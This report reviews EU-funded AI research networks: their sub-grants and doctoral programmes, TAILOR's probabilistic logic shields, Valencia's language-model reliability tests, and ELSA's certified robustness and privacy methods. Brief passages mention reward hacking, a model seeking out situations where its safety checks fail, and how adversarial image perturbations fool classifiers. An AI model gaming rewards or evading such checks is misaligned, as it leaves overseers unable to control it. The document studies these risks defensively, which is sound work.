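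Each company needed a scientific adviser with a relevant doctorate, who had to appear before the committee to explain why the project deserved support. The adviser could not be paid, work on the project or claim rights in the result. The money therefore funded product development at the company, and the link to research depended on the adviser's goodwill.

One winner of ELISE's first call was a French start-up that makes devices for diagnosing skin cancer. It proposed to combine two neural networks to make the diagnosis more reliable and to let doctors understand how the system had reached it, both of which are goals of trustworthy AI. Another winner, a Spanish company, wanted long-range drones to point their cameras correctly at power-line towers.

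ELISE funded 32 company projects in all, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on the network. If each project received the maximum, the total was EUR 1.92 million, or 16 per cent of ELISE's grant.

AI4Media opened its two calls to both researchers and companies. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on AI4Media reports that 20 projects, chosen from more than 150 proposals, were awarded a total of EUR 1 million, an average of EUR 50,000 each. The projects were to develop new AI techniques and applications for the media. This field included some work on harm, such as detecting disinformation, but the calls were not a safety programme.

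ELSA's calls should have been the most useful for safety. More than 200 companies applied to the first, and a jury of people from inside and outside the network chose five, according to CISPA's *The winners of the first ELSA Industry Call have been announced* (2024). Besides the EUR 60,000, each company worked with ELSA researchers for six months. One winner, the French company Sarus, sells software that lets analysts study sensitive data, or train models on it, using differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Sarus hoped to exchange ideas with people who use AI and introduce them to the latest data protection methods.

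Three of the other four winners also had a connection with security or privacy:

- OASYS NOW, in the Netherlands, develops ways to use health data in research without exposing patients.
- QuantPi, in Saarbrücken like CISPA, tests AI systems for risk and performance, and planned to work on AI that detects malware.
- OttCT, in North Macedonia, scans social media for signs of fraud by cryptocurrency companies. It wanted advice on poisoning attacks, in which someone plants misleading data to corrupt a model.

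Algomo, the fifth, builds customer-service chatbots that pass difficult questions to staff. It was the only one of the five whose main product was a general-purpose chatbot, and its stated aim was to make its systems "more adaptable and effective".

For the second call, ELSA asked for methods, software tools and benchmarks, according to idw's *ELSA is funding innovative industry projects on secure and safe AI* (2024). The call covered a very wide range of fields, including cybersecurity, robotics, education technology, logistics, "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Artificial Consciousness", according to idw's *Winners announced* (2025). An independent jury chose seven companies, four in health, two in construction and one in field robotics. The announcement names each company's industry but not the safety problem it meant to solve, so it is hard to tell whether this round did as much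 for secure AI as the first.

| Scheme | Who could benefit | Money per award (EUR) | Awards | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR Connectivity Fund | Researchers moving between TAILOR and outside laboratories | – | – | Scientific board, three deadlines a year |
| HumanE-AI-Net microprojects | Teams from at least two partners | – | Nearly 70 in 18 months | – |
| ELISE open calls | Companies | Up to 60,000 | 32 | Outside experts, then a committee |
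| AI4Media open calls | Researchers and companies | 50,000 on average | 20, from over 150 proposals | Evaluation of written proposals |
| ELSA industry calls | Companies | 60,000 | 12; 5 of them from over 200 applications | Jury |

About one in eight applicants to AI4Media succeeded, compared with at most one in forty in ELSA's first call. Such low success rates waste applicants' time. If each of the 200 companies spent only three days on its application, together they spent 600 working days competing for EUR 300,000.

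Antti Honkela, who leads ELSA's work on privacy, said in CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024) that he had learned a lot from the companies' experience of applying secure AI. But EUR 60,000 is a small sum for creating safety capacity. It pays for one or two engineers for half a year. Companies like Sarus and QuantPi had built their business on privacy or testing before ELSA chose them, so the sub-grant probably sped up work they already intended to do. It could have made more difference at a company like OttCT, which had a product and was only beginning to think about how an attacker might corrupt it.

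### The ELLIS doctoral programme

CORDIS reports that ELISE "recruited" 434 doctoral students and postdocs, more than twice its target of 200, from over 8,000 applicants. Their supervisors were 296 senior scientists from 132 institutions and companies in 17 countries.

ELISE did not hire these people. They belong to the ELLIS PhD and postdoc programme, and ELLIS does not employ or fund its students. According to ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Central Recruiting Process*, the supervisor funds the student from the supervisor's own resources, and the university hires the student under its own rules. ELISE could hardly have paid them all, since 434 people at EUR 50,000 a year each would cost EUR 21.7 million a year, and its entire grant was EUR 12 million over four years.

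ELLIS provides a shared application process and a second supervisor. Prospective students apply once, in the autumn, and can name several possible supervisors across Europe. According to ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, supervisors interview shortlisted candidates in January and February and make offers for places in their own laboratories. An offer may depend on the supervisor finding funding elsewhere. Supervisors tell ELLIS by 1 May who has accepted. By mid-September, the student must have a second supervisor and send ELLIS a letter signed by the student and both supervisors. The student must also gain admission to the home university, which awards the degree, or lose the ELLIS place.

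On the standard academic track, the two supervisors work in different countries, and the student spends at least six months with the second. On the industry track, the second supervisor works at a company laboratory in Europe, and the student spends at least six months there and at least half the time at the university. The company's headquarters can be anywhere, so a student may train at the European laboratory of an American company. A third track pairs a machine-learning researcher with someone from an unrelated field, such as law or biology.

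According to ELLIS, Tobias Lorenz, a doctoral student in Mario Fritz's group at CISPA, was spending time at Oxford in 2024 through the ELLIS programme. Both institutions belonged to ELSA, but only CISPA received EU money for taking part.

The networks paid for some of the travel. ELISE reimbursed up to EUR 2,500 per doctoral student or postdoc, regardless of the number of visits. Over six months abroad, this is a little over EUR 400 a month, enough for train fares and perhaps part of the rent. ELISE's associate partners, which took part in the doctoral programme without belonging to the consortium, got only their travel costs back, according to ELLIS's *ELISE*. ELSA had a similar fund, which was also open to experienced researchers.

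A national scheme was more generous for students going to or from a German site. ELIZA, a graduate school funded by the German Academic Exchange Service, offered scholarships of EUR 1,300 a month for six to twelve months, plus a relocation package, according to ELLIS's *Mobility Programs*.

The networks may have paid for a few of the programme's doctoral positions, because a supervisor at a consortium partner could use the partner's allotment to hire a student. ELSA's median allotment, as calculated earlier, was enough for one student. The supervisors' universities and institutes paid for the other positions from national funds, other European grants or company money. Neither ELISE nor ELSA has published how many students were funded each way, but given the budgets, the networks clearly paid for far fewer.

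This limits what the networks can claim. A shared application portal changes who gets a doctoral position and may attract stronger candidates from further away, but the number of positions depends on how much money supervisors have. Some students did not come through the portal. ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details* describes a second route, open all year, by which supervisors can nominate doctoral students and postdocs who already work with them. Joining ELLIS adds a second supervisor, a stay abroad and a certificate to their existing positions.

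Those additions can still matter for safety. A student working on robustness whose university has one specialist in the subject gains a second one elsewhere. The programme is also very competitive, so supervisors can choose among very good applicants. EPFL's *ELLIS PhD & Postdoc Program* gives the admission rate in a typical round as under 5 per cent of those who register and 5 to 10 per cent of eligible applicants, with about 150 supervisors taking part.

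### How many applicants wanted to work on ELSA's subjects

Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University leads ELSA's work on human oversight. His slide presentation about the network, *ELSA*, lists 3,200 registrations for the ELLIS programme and 1,500 completed applications. Two thirds came from Europe, and over a third were in ELSA's subjects. The figures probably cover a single year, since the 2025/26 round alone attracted more than 3,100 interested candidates.

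A third of 1,500 applicants is 500, though Angelov gives a more cautious figure elsewhere in the presentation, of over 300 applications in ELSA's subjects. At EPFL's admission rates for eligible applicants, 300 to 500 applications would produce 15 to 50 new doctoral students a year. If they all worked on preventing harm, they would add substantially to European research.

ELSA's subjects included explanations of AI decisions and other parts of trustworthy AI. In its 2026 call for applications, ELLIS listed "Safety", "Privacy" and "Robust & Trustworthy ML" among more than thirty research areas, alongside computer vision, robotics and finance, and applicants can be interested in several. The figures show that young researchers want to work in this area, which is relevant to the debate over whether Europe lacks talent or jobs. They do not show that ELSA caused the interest, since students had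 plenty of other reasons to turn to AI safety after the release of ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that ELSA's partners were training people in safety research. According to CISPA, an independent jury at the network's September 2024 assembly gave poster prizes to three doctoral students: Alaa Anani of CISPA and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Jan Wehner of CISPA, and Marlon Tobaben of the University of Helsinki. Their subjects included certifying machine-learning models, defending large language models and finding privacy leaks in image classifiers. All three came from organisations with an allotment from ELSA, so the grant may have paid for their posts, but those organisations had other funds that could have paid for them.

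### AIDA

ELLIS selects students and matches them with supervisors, whereas members of the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) share their lecturers, courses and materials with one another's doctoral students, who stay enrolled at their own universities. A student in a small department can then take a specialised course that nobody there could teach.

By August 2024, according to CORDIS, AIDA had 80 members, 160 lecturers, 82 courses, 243 students and more than 320 educational resources. That is about three students per course and three per member institution, so AIDA can't have been the main source of training at most member universities, but shared courses take little effort to keep running once a lecturer has prepared them. The academy's backers also launched a Junior Fellows Exchange, which funded 88 visits.

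The networks also taught students at their own events. In 2021 HumanE-AI-Net organised the Advanced Course on AI, a four-day school that the European AI association EurAI sponsors. Sixty students came to Berlin and another 50 took part online. The network supplied more than half of the lectures and planned to publish the slides as the blueprint for a course on human-centred AI that any European university could adapt.

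AIDA's figures, like those for the ELLIS programme, cover people and courses in all of AI, so a course on video compression counts the same as one on adversarial attacks. AIDA's contribution to safety depends on how many of the 82 courses dealt with it, but CORDIS does not list their subjects.

### Where the students went

Neither ELLIS nor the networks have published figures on what these doctoral students did next. In its final report, ELISE predicted that the programme's alumni would become Europe's next generation of leading AI researchers and found new companies, but gave no numbers for those who had already graduated. ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis* collects interviews with former students about the programme and their careers, though people who agree to such interviews are likely to be those for whom things went well.

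The gap is serious because keeping graduates in Europe was among the Commission's main reasons for funding the networks. A student who wrote a thesis on model robustness and now works on safety at a European university adds to Europe's lasting capacity. One who left for a company in California may do more for safety worldwide but does not add to that capacity. One who stayed in Europe but moved into advertising technology adds little to either.

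It has only recently become possible to find out where the doctoral students went after graduating. A doctorate takes three to five years in most of Europe, so most students who started in 2021, soon after ELISE began, have finished in the past two years. ELLIS gives them a certificate and membership when they graduate, and could ask them where they work.

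## TAILOR's research on the foundations of trustworthy AI

TAILOR's partners organised their research around the claim that combining learning, optimisation and reasoning makes AI trustworthy. TAILOR says it ran five basic research programmes, one of which was on trustworthiness itself. The draft of its *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* lists the subjects of the other four: formal languages that unite reasoning and learning, learning and reasoning about how to act, social perspectives, and automating the design of AI systems ("AutoAI").

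### Learning, optimisation and reasoning

An ambulance service could use learning, optimisation and reasoning. Learning means finding patterns in data. One program could use records of past emergency calls to predict how many calls will come from each district on a Friday night. Optimisation means finding the best option within limits. A second program could use those predictions to work out where to station twenty ambulances so that patients wait as little as possible. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from written facts and rules. If crews must rest after twelve hours and crew 7 has worked thirteen, a third program could infer that crew 7 can't go out.

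The service has to learn from data to predict where people will fall ill, because nobody could write rules for that. However, a learned model can repeat the mistakes in its data, and it is often hard to find out why it made a particular prediction. A manager can read, dispute and change the rule about rest, but the rule covers only what its author thought of.

Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, one of TAILOR's partners, has used an analogy with human thought to argue for combining learning and reasoning. *How to make logics neurosymbolic*, which he wrote with Marra and colleagues, compares learning to fast thinking, which recognises objects in a picture or answers 2 + 2, and reasoning to slow thinking, which can plan a complex task. The paper argues that AI needs both, and that "neurosymbolic" systems provide both by joining neural networks to logic. The analogy does not show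 how the slow part should be built. People think fast and slow with the same brain, so a neural network might also learn to do both.

### Six dimensions and a handbook

TAILOR divided trustworthiness into six dimensions, which largely follow the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. It also published a *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*, a public wiki for students, researchers and non-experts, with a chapter for each requirement.

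| TAILOR's dimension | Matching EU requirement | What the handbook covers |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Transparency | Explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards, and building models that don't need it |
| Safety and robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Making systems reliable, evaluating them, and managing risk during normal use |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Grounds of discrimination, bias, and ways to measure unfairness |
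| Accountability and reproducibility | Accountability | Responsibility and liability, plus quality standards for developing learning methods |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Attacks on personal data, and why replacing names with codes does not make people anonymous |
| Sustainability | Societal and environmental well-being | Using less computation and fewer resources |

Human agency and oversight has a chapter in the handbook but no dimension of its own. TAILOR also acknowledges that its emphasis differs from the expert group's. For example, it deals more with privacy than with data governance, and more with sustainability than with AI's effects on society. The dimensions also differed in maturity. In CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council, one of the handbook's editors, describes security and privacy protection as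 more consolidated than explainability.

José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, another TAILOR partner, wrote the safety chapter with three co-authors. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Safety and Robustness*, define a safe system as one that does its job without physical or psychological harm, above all to people. The definition extends to how the system stops working and what happens when it does. A robust system stays safe, and if possible useful, under harsh conditions such as errors, damage or manipulation. The chapter divides the field into seven areas:

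- Foundations: general concepts such as uncertainty and value alignment.
- Specification and modelling: describing what a system should do and how it could fail.
- Verification and validation: checking before release that it meets its requirements and behaves as people expect.
- Runtime monitoring and enforcement: watching it in use and bringing it back to a safe state when something goes wrong.
- Human-machine interaction: dealing with problems such as overconfidence when people hand tasks to a machine.
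- Process assurance and certification: documenting development well enough for someone to certify the result.
- Ethics, security and privacy, where they affect safety.

Besides the robustness of image classifiers, the chapter mentions existential risk and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It splits alignment into a question of values (what people want, individually or collectively) and a technical question (how engineers can give a system those goals).

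These are definitions, however, and the chapter offers no method for answering either question. The seven areas also come from a 2019 overview of AI safety by Huáscar Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and others, which predates TAILOR. The grant helped turn specialists' knowledge into a reference work for students, which is useful but doesn't add to the research.

### A shield that reweights actions

De Raedt's group at Leuven produced a new method for runtime enforcement in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent will eventually try something dangerous. A shield is a separate component that uses safety rules to intervene before the agent acts.

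Earlier shields usually accepted or rejected each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) identified two problems with this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. First, such a shield has to treat uncertain sensor readings as certain. Second, the agent learns as if it had freely chosen the actions the shield allowed, so it may never find the best safe behaviour.

The shield calculates how likely each action is to be safe. Neural networks supply the agent's preferences and the sensor readings. A short program in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with probabilities, combines these with human-written safety rules. In the paper's example, a car's sensor gives an 80 per cent chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90 per cent chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating therefore leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72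 and is safe with probability 0.28.

The shield then adjusts the agent's policy, meaning the probability π with which it picks each action *a* in a situation *s*:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here π⁺ is the new policy. P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, and P(safe | s) is the average of this probability over all actions, weighted by how often the old policy would pick each one. Dividing by this average makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

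Suppose that the car can only accelerate or brake, that its policy is to accelerate 60 per cent of the time, and that braking is always safe:

| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.30 |
| Brake | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.00 | – | 0.568 | 1.00 |

The probability of a safe step rises from 0.57 to 0.79. Yang and colleagues prove that this adjustment never makes a policy less safe by the shield's own estimate. The gain equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities divided by their average, and a variance is never negative. If every available action is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

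In this example the car still has a 21 per cent chance of crashing. Yang and colleagues therefore also train the agent to prefer safe actions by adding a penalty, −log P(safe | s), that grows as the policy becomes more dangerous. They can do this because the shield's calculation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the neural network would affect safety. The agent also learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

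In the experiments, the best penalty weight was generally between 0.1 and 1. Raising it to 5 reduced the agents' reward and, in most tasks, increased the number of accidents.

### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested the method in two versions each of three simple video games. In Stars the agent collects stars and avoids fires, in Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the agent must keep a car off the grass. They compared an agent without a shield, one with a shield that rejects actions, and one with the new probabilistic shield. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment five times. The table shows safety violations during training on a scale from 0 to 1, with slightly unreliable sensors for both shields.

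| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

On average the probabilistic shield reduced violations from 0.78 to 0.33, or by 58 per cent (the paper's own summary figure is 51.3 per cent). Agents with the shield also earned slightly more reward on average than those without one. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, as AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) reported.

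In Car Racing, agents with the rejecting shield broke the safety rule more often than agents with no shield, even when the sensors were perfect. The sensors detected grass next to the car but not the car's momentum, so an action could pass the shield's check and still take the car off the track. The probabilistic shield used the same sensors, but its agents could take small risks and learn from them.

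### What the shield cannot guarantee

The probabilistic shield makes accidents less likely but does not rule them out. The proof that it helps applies to the probability that the ProbLog program calculates, which differs from the real probability if a rule is wrong or a sensor misses something. The researchers also prove that training converges to the best policy, but only when the agent has perfect safety information in every situation.

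Another limitation of the shield is its short lookahead. In Pacman, the violation score fell from 0.82 when looking one step ahead to 0.65 with two steps and 0.57 with three. But each additional step requires more sensors and a much larger calculation. Between one step and four, the size of the compiled program grew from 116 to 373,676, and the evaluation time rose from 0.01 seconds to 27 seconds, which is far too slow for driving a car.

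The Leuven group has since found a way to avoid part of this problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) apply the shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A manoeuvre is safe only if every step is, so one with ten steps, each 98 per cent safe, is about 82 per cent safe overall (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). Calculating a manoeuvre's safety in advance would require a model of how the world responds to each action, so the researchers train a second network to estimate it from experience.

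The researchers tested this in a simulated city. On one map, the agent had a 30 per cent chance at every step of repeating its previous action regardless of the one it chose, much as a car can't stop at once. On that map, the new method had 98 per cent fewer violations than the 2023 shield with an estimator trained beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer with one that learned during the run. The researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors had no errors, which removes some of the uncertainty that the original shield was meant to handle.

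In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the Amsterdam researchers Chatterji and Acar (2025) extended the shields to situations with several agents. The Leuven group has used the shields in the computer game MiniHack, in a paper that CORDIS lists among the results of a European Research Council grant.

TAILOR's contribution to this research is harder to judge, because the group had many other funders and might well have done the work anyway. Yang and colleagues acknowledged TAILOR's grant, number 952215, but also the Research Foundation – Flanders, the Flemish government's AI programme, KU Leuven's research fund and a Swedish programme that the Wallenberg foundation finances. De Raedt had helped to create ProbLog by 2007, before TAILOR existed. The 2026 paper lists Flemish, Swedish and other EU funding but not TAILOR, so the research has continued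 beyond the grant.

### How the Valencia group tests language models

Shields protect agents from dangers that someone can describe in advance, but it is hard to know where a large language model will fail because it produces text on almost any subject. Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia has worked on this problem for several years. Valencia's membership of TAILOR doesn't show that the grant paid for the work, but the work's subject is close to that of the handbook chapter.

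In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The five tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information, such as picking the domain out of an email address. The researchers phrased each task in 15 ways that a person might naturally use. They also estimated what percentage of people would fail each question, and marked each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant, meaning the model did not really answer.

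Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they still failed on some easy questions, so users could not rely on them even for tasks that looked simple. No LLaMA model got even 60 per cent of the easiest questions right. The newer models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often missed. The wording of a question also affected results, so a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

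The newest of these models date from 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the dependence on wording remains. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models with nearly equal scores can differ in reliability when testers rephrase a request.

The group has moved on from measuring reliability to predicting it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), which the group wrote with researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere, defines 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then used 15 models' answers to estimate how high a demand each model could handle on each scale.

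They illustrate the idea with four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. The profile therefore both predicts and explains the failure. For actual forecasts, the researchers trained a separate program on the ratings. It predicted success on individual questions better than systems without the scales did, especially for new kinds of task. *Scales++* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions that cost less to run.

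Better predictions would help a hospital or company avoid giving a model tasks it is likely to get wrong. But the predictions concern the model's ability, and a model can also do harm by successfully completing a task it should have refused. The researchers suggest that others could extend the scales to cover tendencies that affect safety.

### Have large models overtaken the thesis?

TAILOR's partners wrote their proposal before large language models transformed the field, and the draft roadmap had to add a section on foundation models because they had since gained momentum. These models are awkward for TAILOR's thesis because they are neural networks that have learned to do much of the slow thinking for which De Raedt wanted logic. The models have become much better at mathematics, programming and planning through more training and by writing out intermediate steps, mostly without a built-in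 logic program. Zhou and colleagues found that models that reason this way gained in logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction.

But TAILOR's main claim was about trust, where logic has a different advantage. People can inspect a written rule and prove what follows from it. The steps a model writes out can look convincing and still be wrong, and nobody can read the model's billions of parameters to establish that it will never do a particular thing.

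A fellowship project at KU Leuven is developing a general framework for combining neural networks with logic. CORDIS gives the example of monitoring sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network turns raw hospital data into probabilities, and a logic program uses them to assess the patient's risk, so that doctors can follow the reasoning. The project is meant for fields where ordinary neural networks are currently unsuitable.

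Ascari and colleagues explain that traditional shields can guarantee long-term safety only with a complete model of the environment. The Leuven shields do not need a complete model, but they do not guarantee long-term safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues the research on stronger guarantees. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the standard mathematical model of an agent's choices and their uncertain results.

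Demanding guarantees makes most sense when people can say exactly what must not happen, such as a warehouse robot entering a square with a person in it. A rule like "Do not mislead the user" is not usable in this way, because the shield would have to detect misleading answers. It would probably need another neural network to do so, and the guarantee would be no more reliable than that network.

Shields could still help control general-purpose models that act on a user's behalf. A written rule can stop an agent from deleting files or sending money without permission, whatever the agent's reasons. But the sensor errors in Yang and colleagues' experiments were accidental. A model trying to get around its checks would look for situations in which they fail, and neither Leuven paper tested that.

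The other obstacle is computing time, and the Leuven fellowship project's main task is to make reasoning with probabilities fast enough for practical use. It plans to use approximate calculations with a formal limit on their error. These would give a weaker guarantee than exact reasoning, but a hospital could realistically run them.

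## ELSA's research on secure and safe AI

ELSA's researchers shared the Leuven group's interest in proofs. They wanted to prove that a small change to a picture cannot fool a classifier, and that a published analysis cannot reveal much about any one person in the data. They had no comparable proofs for human oversight or language models, and relied on interviews, tests and public competitions.

### Three grand challenges and six use cases

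ELSA set itself three "grand challenges", one for each of its research programmes. CORDIS lists them in the project's objective:

- Robustness guarantees and certification: proving that a system keeps working when someone tampers with its input.
- Private and robust collaborative learning at scale: letting several organisations train a model together without exposing their data or allowing one of them to sabotage the result.
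- Human-in-the-loop decision making: finding technical and legal arrangements under which people can supervise a system in a meaningful way.

The network tested its methods on six use cases. A research institution and a company lead each one, according to ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*.

| Use case | Research lead | Company | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | European Molecular Biology Laboratory | NVIDIA | Analysing genomic and clinical data from across Europe without pooling it |
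| Autonomous driving | Max Planck Society | Valeo | Recognising road scenes in unexpected conditions |
| Robotics | KTH | PAL Robotics | Learning from human demonstrations while protecting personal data |
| Multimedia | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Leonardo | Detecting deepfakes and manipulated media |
| Cybersecurity | CINI | Pluribus One | Detecting malicious software as it changes |
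| Document intelligence | Computer Vision Center | Yooz | Answering questions about confidential documents |

Each of the six systems has a fairly narrow job, which makes it possible to define failure. For example, a car's camera system fails if it misses a pedestrian. None of the six is a general-purpose assistant, whose possible failures would be hard to list in full.

### Why ELSA wanted guarantees

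According to ELLIS Freiburg, ELSA prefers proofs to heuristics (defences that work in tests but have no proof behind them) because heuristics encourage an arms race. Attackers find a way round a published defence, and someone else then publishes a better one. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) adds that a future attack could break such a defence, making any promise based on it false.

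ELSA took its approach from cybersecurity. Researchers first write down a threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change. They then try to prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed, which would permanently rule out a whole class of attacks. In ordinary machine learning, developers try to make the average error small, but a system that does very well on average can still fail badly in the worst cases, which attackers look for.

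### Adversarial examples and randomised smoothing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each number to make a wrong label more likely. Each change is too small to see, but together about 150,000 of them can change a classifier's answer.

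Randomised smoothing is one way to prove that a classifier resists such changes. It works with any classifier, because it needs only the answers:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the classifier to label every copy.
3. Give the label that wins the most votes.

Suppose 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a road sign get the label "stop". If an attacker alters the original picture slightly, the new noisy copies will look much like the old ones, because the noise is far larger than the alteration. Most of the votes therefore have to stay the same. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the attacker can go before the result might change. Treating all the other labels as a single rival, the distance is

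R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the winning label's share of the votes, and a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance of 0.5 can reduce the vote for "stop" from 99 to 91 per cent at most. At a distance of 1.16 the vote could fall to 50 per cent, and beyond that "stop" is no longer guaranteed to win.

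| Winning share p | R with σ = 0.15 | R with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.46 | 1.55 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p. But it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p tends to fall.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker can change every one of the 150,528 values by 0.003 and stay within a radius of 1.16. That is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.73 (the square root of three), which is outside the radius, and putting a sticker on a stop sign gives a much larger one. The classifier may still read the sign correctly, but nobody has proved that it will.

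Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real neural network either, so researchers estimate it from a sample and allow for sampling error. To be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99, they need at least 688 noisy copies, all of which must get the same label. A car that has to recognise a sign in a fraction of a second can't easily run its network 688 times.

### Certifying an explanation

ELSA's researchers applied this method to the explanations people use to check a classifier. Attribution methods produce a heat map showing which pixels mattered most to a decision. A doctor could use one to see whether a system that reports a tumour based its decision on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. An attacker can completely change many heat maps with an alteration that is too small to see and does not change the classifier's answer. The doctor would then be relying on a false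 explanation of the system's decision.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify heat maps one pixel at a time. Earlier guarantees covered only the similarity between two whole maps, a single number that a doctor can't use to judge which parts to trust. The new method makes noisy copies of the picture and produces a map for each, marking the top K per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It certifies each pixel that gets the same label often enough across the copies and abstains on the others.

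The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They made 100 noisy copies of each picture, with noise of σ = 0.15, and set the required share at 75 per cent, which gives the radius of 0.10 in the table above. Because that share was low, 100 copies were enough.

RISE and LRP did best overall. RISE hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the classifier's answer changes, while LRP traces the answer back through the layers of the network. When the researchers calculated the maps at the level of the input picture, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels and LRP came second. The other methods that work backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels. In a picture of a fish, LRP's certified pixels marked the eye at K = 5 per cent and covered the whole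 fish at 50 per cent.

But a stable explanation can still be useless. Anani and colleagues found that two of the oldest methods had very high certification rates for maps calculated at the network's last spatial layer, because these maps showed nearly the same grid pattern whatever was in the picture. The researchers discovered this with a second test, in which they joined four pictures into a square and checked whether the important pixels lay in the right one. The two old methods did no better than chance, while RISE, LRP and a third method, which slides a mask across the picture, were almost perfect at K = 10 per cent.

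Their third test was to delete the certified pixels and see whether the classifier became less confident. Its confidence fell steeply for RISE and LRP, as it should if those pixels mattered. It also fell for the two methods with grid patterns, probably because deleting a grid of pixels damages any picture. A hospital choosing an explanation method would therefore need all three tests.

The radius in these experiments is very small. At a distance of 0.10, an attacker can change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each. The certificate improves on having no guarantee for individual pixels, but it would not cover a different scanner or a slightly different camera angle.

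ELSA partly funded the paper, which came from CISPA and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Its first author, Alaa Anani, was one of the doctoral students who had won a poster prize at the network's 2024 assembly. Smoothing predates ELSA, and so does its extension to methods that label every pixel, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2021. The paper's new step was to treat an explanation as a labelling problem so that the existing theorem would apply.

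According to CORDIS, ELSA's researchers also made robustness tests more reliable. A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack had a bug, and ELSA describes debugging tools that look for common signs of such bugs. Angelov reports that Ledda and colleagues published a paper in 2026 on attacks against a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which a car would use to decide when to hand over to the driver.

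### What differential privacy promises

For privacy, ELSA relied mainly on differential privacy, the technique that Sarus, one of the winners of its industry call, sells. It compares what would happen with and without one person's data. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let M be an algorithm that analyses them and includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

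Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less difference the record can make.

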